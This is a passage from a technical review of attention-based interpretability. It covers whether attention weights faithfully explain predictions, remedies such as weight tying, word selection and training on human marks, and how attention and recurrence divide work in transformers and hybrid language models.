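| Data set | Ordinary | Appended | Tied | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| World or business news | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Hockey or baseball | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
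| Type of anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

Tying made every model more dependent on its weights and lowered the normal F1 score by at most 1.2 points. Appending the word's vector made little difference on four of the five data sets, probably because the output layer could still use the mixed hidden state. Filling in masked words gave less consistent results, and with the dot-product score it made the film review models slightly less sensitive to shuffling than ordinary ones.

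After tying, most neutral words no longer predicted the class by themselves. For SST, the average probability from a single state fell from 0.71 to 0.59. This change is desirable if a large weight is supposed to pick out an important word.

Tutek and Šnajder treat sensitivity to shuffled attention weights as a sign of interpretability because it leaves fewer alternative explanations. But a model can be sensitive to its weights and still have misleading attention maps, as the code of letters shows. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof". They had no data on which words people considered relevant, and in preliminary tests the method's benefit often shrank when they added more LSTM layers.

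### Sparse weights and other changes to attention

Another idea is to make attention sparse, so that only a few items have any weight. This makes the map easier to read, but Bibal and colleagues report that Meister and colleagues (2021) found lower agreement with other importance measures and concluded that sparsity makes explanations less faithful. One possible reason is that each hidden state can still mix information from many words. If a single hidden state summarizes the whole review, a model can put all its weight on that state, and the map will highlight one word even though the prediction may depend on many.

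Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead changed what the weights multiply. Their model gives each word an additional learned score s_i, specific to the word itself, and computes

c = Σ_i α_i · s_i · h_i

This lets the model reduce the contribution of a word that has a large weight but little relevance to the task. Bibal and colleagues report that the method improved on the explanation methods it was compared with.

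In 2021 Moradi and colleagues used their translation tests to train a model, penalizing it when its output stayed the same after they shuffled the attention weights, made them equal or removed the largest one. According to Bibal and colleagues, this made attention more faithful and improved performance. But the same three tests defined faithfulness, so the model's attention weights might still fail a different test.

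### Selecting words first

A stricter remedy is to divide the model into two parts. The first selects a few words, and the second predicts from those words alone. The second part can't use a word that the first left out, but the selected words may still be an incomplete explanation, because the first part reads the whole text and can pass on information through which words it selects.

Bai and colleagues tested this with L2X, a method that explains another model's predictions by selecting a fixed number of words. They measured how often the explained model gave its original output when it received only the selected words. With 10 words selected from each IMDB review, it did so 89.2 per cent of the time.

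They then also gave the selecting part the explained model's prediction. The score fell to 48.8 per cent, about chance level for two classes. The selecting part now often chose common words such as "and", or rare words that the system replaced with a generic unknown-word marker. It had apparently learned to signal the prediction through these choices. L2X's own predicting part could learn this code during training, but the explained model never had.

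Bai and colleagues proposed two ways to prevent this:

- Random pretraining teaches the later layers with randomly selected words, freezes them, and only then trains the selecting part. The later layers never have a chance to learn a code.
- Instance weighting multiplies the loss for each example by P(y) / P(y | m), where y is the label and m the selection. An example counts for less if the selection alone makes its label easy to guess.

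Random pretraining raised the IMDB score to 97.1 per cent, and instance weighting to 94.3 per cent. Random pretraining did worse on images of handwritten digits, scoring 66.3 per cent compared with 99.8 per cent for instance weighting, probably because a few random pixels rarely reveal a digit.

Both methods also reduced the use of the letters A to D in most of the earlier tests. With the more complex network, instance weighting raised the letters' share of the attention weight from 17.0 to 20.5 per cent in positive reviews and lowered it from 85.2 to 20.8 per cent in negative ones, so their total share no longer indicated the rating.

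A high score on this test shows that the selected words are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the model relied on them when it processed the full text. If the selecting part is given the prediction, it could select ten favourable words from a mixed review even if the model had based its rating on others.

### Training attention on human marks

The last remedy is to train a model to attend to the words or regions that people consider important. Bibal and colleagues describe several versions for text. In one, Zhong and colleagues (2019) penalized differences between the model's weights and people's. Strout and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of training made explanations more acceptable to users and could also improve performance. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) has the same goal, and its title uses the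 word "plausible" rather than "faithful".

This training makes attention maps more plausible because it rewards maps that resemble people's choices. Its effect on faithfulness depends on whether the model learns to use the marked words or only to highlight them while still relying on others. Pruthi and colleagues had already trained models whose attention maps hid the words they used.

Recent work on images claims an improvement in both. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, trained image classifiers with segmentation masks, which outline the object in each picture. Their maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find the regions that support a class, so they are not attention weights. The training loss is

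classification loss + λ · (average map value outside the mask − average map value inside it)

On pet photographs, the map and mask overlapped by 67 to 80 per cent for six networks. The overlap was 3 to 5 per cent when training used regions that another model had guessed. Hundal and colleagues also report that faithfulness, which they define as how much the highlighted regions influence the decision, improved by more than 35 per cent over recent work. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

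Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) warn against treating overlap as evidence of faithfulness in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to identify three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients. They also trained it so that its Grad-CAM map would move with the image when they flipped or cropped it. The table compares this network with one trained only to classify.

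| Measure | Classification only | With the additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Restoring highlighted pixels (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deleting highlighted pixels (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing highlighted regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps overlapped more with the tumours, but of the three faithfulness scores, one improved, one got worse and one didn't change. The study used one data set and one random seed. It isn't a direct test of training on human marks, because its training goal didn't use the outlines of the tumours. It also doesn't contradict Hundal and colleagues, who measured overlap and faithfulness separately, as Akter and colleagues recommend.

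The brain scans show why separate measurements matter. Earlier research found that a network can predict tumour type in this data set without using the tumour itself, partly from which slice of the brain the scan shows. If a network does this, a faithful map should highlight areas outside the tumour. Training the map to stay inside the tumour's outline would help only if the network also stopped using those other areas. Otherwise doctors would see a convincing map and be less likely to notice that the network still relied on them.

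## Attention and recurrence in transformers and hybrid language models

Most experiments in the dispute over attention used a model with one attention layer on top of an LSTM. Current language models have dozens of layers, usually with many sets of attention weights in each, and some combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Some of the findings about LSTMs follow from the arithmetic of weighted averages, so they apply to these models too. But a single attention map covers a much smaller part of the computation in these models, and it is harder to say what produced the map.

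### Many heads in many layers

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which has no hidden state that passes from word to word. Each token attends directly to the other tokens in the text. Kadem and Zheng give the calculation for one attention head. Learned matrices turn each token's vector x_i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i, and the head computes

α_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

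output_i = Σ_j α_ij · v_j

where d is the number of components in a key. Longer keys tend to give larger dot products, and very large scores make softmax almost a hard choice, which blocks the gradient. Dividing by √d counteracts this.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their outputs with another matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. A small network then processes each position separately. When a model generates text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

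The LSTM that Jain and Wallace tested has 179 attention weights for a film review of 179 words. BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it produces 144 attention maps, with about 4.6 million weights in total, for a text of 179 tokens. The token labels on these maps are accurate only in the first layer, because from the second layer on, each vector mixes information from several tokens, as an LSTM's hidden states do.

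### Where a head looks and what it moves

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) follows Elhage and colleagues in dividing a head into two circuits. The query and key matrices decide where information comes from:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

The value and output matrices decide what the head moves from there:

contribution_ij = α_ij · W_O W_V x_j

An attention map shows only the weights α_ij, not the information each head copies. Two heads could have identical maps, both giving "dog" a weight of 0.9 when they process "it", even if one copies the information that the noun is singular and the other copies the information that it refers to an animal.

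Researchers can find out what information an attention head moves, which an attention map does not show, by multiplying the attention weights by the value and output matrices. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) does this for models of biological cells to calculate how much each source token adds to a feature in a later layer. This method does not explain why the attention weights have the values they do.

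### Attention sinks

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put it on a token with little content, which researchers call an attention sink. In BERT, the sink is the marker between sentences, and its short value vectors cancel most of the effect of its large weights. In many later models, the sink is the first token of the text.

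*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) gives examples from models that answer a question with a phrase from a supplied text. One head in Vicuna puts almost all its attention weight on the answer phrase. A head in Llama-3-8B also attends to the first token, but its largest weight within the supplied text is still on the answer. Someone who knows about attention sinks can ignore the first token and find the answer from either head's weights.

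The paper uses the Vicuna head to trace answers back to their source. This practical use of attention weights as an explanation has better support than most, because the head belongs to a circuit that the researchers had identified for this task. Picking a head only because its attention map looked convincing would not provide that support.

### Combining the maps of several layers

A token can affect the output through many routes. Information may move from the first word to the fifth in one layer and from the fifth to the last in another, so the final layer's map would highlight only the fifth. Attention rollout, a method by Abnar and Zuidema, follows such routes by multiplying the maps of successive layers. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write it as

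ρ = (I + A_L) · … · (I + A_2) · (I + A_1)

A_1 is the first layer's attention map, averaged over its heads. The identity matrix I stands for the part of each token's vector that the layer passes on unchanged. Halving each factor keeps its rows summing to 1.

Take a text of two tokens and a model of two layers. The second token gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer one and 0.2 in layer two. After adding the identity and halving, its rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.9). The first token's share of the final vector at position two is

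0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.4 = 0.46

The last layer's map shows only 0.2 for this token, so a reader would underestimate how much could have come from the token. But rollout has most of the faults of the maps it multiplies. It counts all heads equally and ignores both the value vectors and the networks between the attention layers, so a sink with a large weight still gets a large share.

### Removing a head

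Researchers can test whether a head matters by setting its output to zero and running the model again. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 for BERT's 144 heads and found that most contributed very little. Removing some of the heads with the largest average attention weights barely affected the model's performance, while some heads that looked minor were critical.

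The finding resembles the one for LSTM classifiers, but the test is different. Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the vectors that the weights multiply, whereas removing a head removes both. If accuracy drops, the head was useful, but this doesn't show that its attention map describes what the head did.

A small drop in performance after removing a head can be misleading if another head performs the same function. Kadem and Zheng also warn that setting a head's output to zero may give later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Some researchers therefore replace the output with its average over many texts.

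### Induction heads

Researchers can sometimes explain why a head attends where it does. A well-known case is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later "Ada" again, the head helps to predict "Quill". This takes three steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at "Quill" now also contains the information that "Ada" came before it.
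2. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches keys at positions preceded by "Ada", so it gives "Quill" a large weight.
3. Its value and output matrices copy "Quill" and make that word more probable as the next one.

The induction head's map has a bright square linking the second "Ada" to "Quill". The square correctly marks the source of the prediction, but a reader might think the model had learned in training that these names belong together. If the three-step account is right instead, switching off the earlier head should move the weight away from "Quill" even though the text stays the same, and the induction head should work equally well for an invented name. Researchers can test both predictions by intervening on the model, but not by looking at the map alone.

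### Circuit tracing and the pattern itself

Circuit tracing looks for such chains of steps behind a single prediction. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes it, the method replaces the small networks between attention layers with an approximation in which each vector is a sum of many possible features, few of which are active at once. The result is a graph from the input tokens through the active features to the possible next words. The weight of each connection is the source feature's activity times its effect on the target.

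The usual version keeps the attention weights fixed while calculating these effects. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image-generation model, acknowledges that its graph therefore shows where information flows through attention but not why the model attends there. It notes that earlier work on language models had the same limitation. The contributions calculated in RETAIN, the medical records model, also don't explain why the model attends where it does.

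*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) belongs to a growing line of work on the missing question, "why did the model attend to this token?" One approach is to split the score into parts. If each token's vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) · M_ab · f_b(j)

Here f_a(i) is the activity of feature a at token i, and M_ab is a fixed number that the query and key matrices determine. Suppose the attending token has a "verb" feature with activity 2, and an earlier token has a "subject" feature with activity 3 and a "plural" feature with activity 1. If M is 0.8 for verb and subject and 0.1 for verb and plural, the first pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8 to the score and the second contributes 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, for a total of 5.

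Such an explanation is readable only if a few pairs dominate. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* found that most coefficients were close to zero and one pair was much stronger than any other. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key matrices themselves into parts. The contributions of all pairs of parts add up to the full attention score, and a reader can select some pairs to see which portion of the attention pattern they produce.

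These sums explain scores, and softmax then compares each score with all the others. A score of 5 gives a large weight if the other tokens score 0, and a small one if several score 8. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) measures the effect on the weights directly. It removes a feature from the input to the query, recomputes the weights α′ and calculates

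KL = Σ_j α_j · ln(α_j / α′_j)

The result is 0 if the pattern stays the same and grows the more it changes. This shows whether the head's pattern depended on the feature. The feature's name, such as "subject", is a human interpretation that needs its own test.

### Attention without softmax is recurrent

A transformer has to store the key and value of every earlier token and compare each new query with all the keys. Linear attention avoids this by leaving out softmax. The output for token t is then

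output_t = Σ_(i≤t) v_i (k_i · q_t)

Since the same query multiplies every key, the model can add up the rest beforehand. It keeps a matrix S and updates it once per token:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

output_t = S_t q_t

The product v_t k_tᵀ is a table containing every component of the value multiplied by every component of the key. Expanding S_t q_t gives the same sum as above. S_t is a hidden state of fixed size, so linear attention is a recurrent network. Softmax attention can't be rewritten this way because exp(k_i · q_t) doesn't split into one factor for the key and another for the query.

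Many versions of linear attention also divide by the sum of the weights. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) show in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* that this needs only a second running sum, so a head whose keys and values each have d numbers has a state of d² + d numbers.

Suppose the values are single numbers and the model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). Then S = (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. If the model then stores 7 under (1, 0), S becomes (12, 3) and the same query returns 12, the sum of the old and new values.

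The delta rule corrects this by writing only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. In the notation used here, the version that Cui (2026) presents in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* is

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Keys have length 1, and β_t, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model writes. With β = 1 in the example, the state returns 5, which is 2 less than the new value of 7, so S becomes (7, 3) and the query now returns 7. The new value replaces the old one, much as if a neural Turing machine had erased the slot before adding to it. Gated DeltaNet, a common design in current models, also multiplies the old state by a gate between 0 and 1, like the forget gate in an LSTM.

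Overwriting becomes a problem when keys overlap. Suppose the model next stores 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Before the update, the state returns 6.6 for that key, so the difference is 3.4 and S becomes (9.04, 5.72). The query (1, 0) now returns 9.04 instead of 7, although the model stored nothing new under that key. A state with two-component keys can hold only two independent associations.

A larger state can store more pairs but still has a limit. In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) trained small models to recall pairs of symbols. Gated DeltaNet failed once there were too many pairs, while softmax transformers could store a large number. Brösamle's alternative, a form of hard attention that selects only the most recent token whose key exactly matches the query, also stored many pairs. Its training starts with a soft version of the attention and gradually hardens it.

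Cui keeps the recurrent state and adds, in each layer, exact copies of the 64 tokens that changed the state most, measured by β_t times the length of the difference. In a model with 340 million parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, from 27.3 to 22.9.

### Drawing a map for a recurrent layer

A linear-attention layer has no softmax weights to print, but the number k_i · q_t plays the same part in its sum. Ali and colleagues derived such implied weights for Mamba, a recurrent design whose parameters change with the input. For one channel, meaning one component of the token vectors, a Mamba layer computes

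h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

output_t = C_t h_t

Substituting each state into the next one turns the output at position i into a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights

α̃_ij = C_i · A_i · A_(i-1) · … · A_(j+1) · B_j

C_i acts like a query and B_j like a key. The product of the A terms gives how much of token j's contribution remains. Suppose the state is a single number, B is always 1, A_2 = 0.9, A_3 = 0.5 and C_3 = 2. At position three, the implied weights on the first, second and third inputs are then 0.9, 1 and 2.

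These weights describe the recurrent sum exactly, but they differ from softmax weights in two ways that matter when plotting them. They add up to 3.9 in the example, so they aren't shares of a whole. They can also be negative, which a map shaded from white to black can't show. In the delta-rule example, the final answer to the query (1, 0) is 9.04, and the implied weights on the stored values 5, 3, 7 and 10 are 0, −0.48, 0.64 and 0.60. The first value has no weight because the model overwrote it, and the second has a negative weight, so raising it would lower the answer.

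Mamba also has far more maps to read than a transformer. A small image version has 384 channels in each layer, each with its own map, while a comparable transformer has three heads. Ali and colleagues average the channels before applying rollout, so positive and negative weights can cancel. The implied weights also leave out the step that mixes neighbouring inputs before the recurrent sum and the gate that multiplies the result afterwards.

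Ali and colleagues report that their maps did about as well on tests of explanations as maps from transformers of similar size. This result does not mean that either kind of map fully explains a model's prediction.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, which need little memory, with a few softmax-attention layers, which keep exact copies of earlier keys and values. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) points out that this returns to the original arrangement, in which attention complemented a recurrent encoder and decoder. The paper cites a comparison of eight-billion-parameter models in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers did better than both a purely recurrent model and a purely attention-based one.

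According to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), most hybrids alternate recurrent and attention layers, while some put both mechanisms in the same block. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. The small Granite-4.0-H models have 36 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side.

Ye and colleagues proved that adding linear recurrent layers can't always make up for having fewer attention layers. Their task requires L steps, each depending on the result of the one before, and the model can't write out intermediate steps. A transformer of modest size can solve it with L + 1 attention layers, but a hybrid with L − 1 attention layers can't, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each one, unless its heads are very large relative to the text. For three steps, that is about 134 million linear layers after each attention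 layer. The task is theoretical, and Ye and colleagues say that its practical implications still need testing.

### What each kind of layer carries

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed one kind of component at a time from two hybrid language models and used random removals as a control. Removing either attention or the recurrent pathway substantially reduced performance, so both matter, but this test doesn't distinguish their functions.

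In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested attention and recurrence separately. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then erased either the recurrent state or the attention keys and values before asking a question. With only the keys and values left, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at looking up an item in a list or dictionary, but with only the recurrent state they found no items.

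The result was the opposite for instructions about how to answer. When models had read "Answer only in French" and were left with only the recurrent state, they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy at using the requested language. With only the attention store, accuracy was about 1 per cent. A model could then still name French as the requested language, but it did so in English.

Erasing one store leaves a combination that never occurs in training, which could explain part of these losses, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention store from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context contained a dictionary and an instruction about language. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the fact in the answer came from the context that supplied the attention store, and the answer's language came from the context that supplied the recurrent state.

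Attention maps have a serious limitation in hybrid models. If a hybrid is instructed to write in French, a map could show a large weight on "French" when the model reports that instruction, but no map of the attention layers would show how the instruction made the model write in French.

The recurrent state also stored the words imprecisely. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this state often misidentified "sleep" as a word on the list. They made the same mistake with "sunlight" after "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the attention store, the models correctly rejected both words.

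Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested longer tasks. They let information pass from the earlier text to the current part only through attention in one condition and only through recurrence in another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed games for Qwen3.5-4B, before and after further training on such tasks.

| Task | Both pathways | Attention only | Recurrence only |
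|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, before | 30.2 | 20.2 | 5.1 |
| Questions, after | 34.6 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Text game, before | 27.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Text game, after | 78.5 | 52.0 | 4.0 |

Attention alone did much better than recurrence alone, and further training widened the gap. When recurrence carried no information across, the model still lost about a third of its correct answers on the original questions, so the recurrent state contributes even though it can do little by itself. Attention alone preserved 63 per cent of the model's accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the text and 46 per cent when it did not.

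Lee and colleagues then added a training loss for passes in which attention couldn't reach the earlier text. This forced the model to carry more in its recurrent state. Average accuracy on questions rose by 3.9 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 5.2 for Nemotron-H, compared with ordinary training with the same amount of computation. How much a model relies on its attention layers rather than its recurrent layers therefore depends partly on training. An attention map might account for less of the answer after such training, even if the model's design is unchanged.

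### Following a key between layers

*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) studied questions that need two lookups. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To answer where the ball is, the model first has to find "Alice" and then use it as a key to find "garden".

Kale and colleagues took the vector at the last token of one story, where Alice is in the office, and put it into the same layer of another story, where she is in the garden. The model should favour "office" if the vector already contains the answer, or "garden" if the vector contains only the key and the model still has to look Alice up in the new story.

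In Nemotron-H, "garden" gained before the last attention layer and "office" after it. Attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of the conversion from key to answer, although they make up 4 of the 28 layers that combine information from different tokens. Eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced almost the whole effect. Earlier recurrent layers had carried the key to that layer. The attention map for those heads would show the lookup of Alice's location, but not the earlier computation that selected Alice as the key.

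Some lookups also took place in layers that have no attention weights to plot. Kale and colleagues swapped two people's locations in the memories of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, the swap shifted the odds towards the new location by factors of 1.3 to 2.7. It rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had usually given the original answer a clear lead. Because the first choice rarely changed, the result is easier to reconcile with the zero accuracy that Afendulev and colleagues found for recurrence alone. It also helps that the two studies used different models and that three of Kale and colleagues' hybrids showed no such effect.

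### Recurrent layers that build the query

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, traced one attention pattern back to the recurrent layers that produced it. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the ability to answer appears abruptly at one softmax-attention layer, which they call the reader. Three recurrent layers come just before it.

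Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger". When they copied the output of the three recurrent layers at the final position from the first prompt to the second, the model gave the value for "banana" in 99 per cent of such pairs, and the reader's attention moved to that entry. The figure was 97 or 98 per cent for other ways of writing the dictionary. Copying only the recurrent state of these layers worked equally well, but copying the output of any other recurrent block had no effect.

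They also calculated attention with queries and keys from different runs. When only the query came from a run without the three layers, the correct entry got the most attention in about half of the prompts, compared with all of them when only the keys came from that run. So the recurrent layers mainly build the query that softmax attention uses to find the entry.

This explains what causes an attention pattern. A map of the reader would highlight the entry for "mango" and give the right source for "wood", but no attention map contains the recurrent state that causes the highlight. More than one model also seems to share the mechanism. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding layers in Granite models with those from Qwen3.5, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two, accuracy was 92 to 94 per cent. It was at most 1 per cent when they removed the layers without replacing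 them.

Removing the three layers from Qwen3.5-9B produced a result much like Jain and Wallace's. The reader's weight on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly. Its preference for the correct value over an alternative fell by about half. Later attention layers recovered the answer using a weaker signal from other recurrent layers. The model with 0.8 billion parameters had less of this backup, and the same removal reduced its accuracy to 13 per cent.

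The task is artificial, and the mechanism is harder to isolate in larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the mechanism is spread over several groups of recurrent layers, which guide different readers. Copying the output of one group no longer changed the answer, but copying the outputs of all the groups together changed it in 98 per cent of cases. Explaining that model's answer would require the attention maps of several readers and the recurrent states behind each of them.
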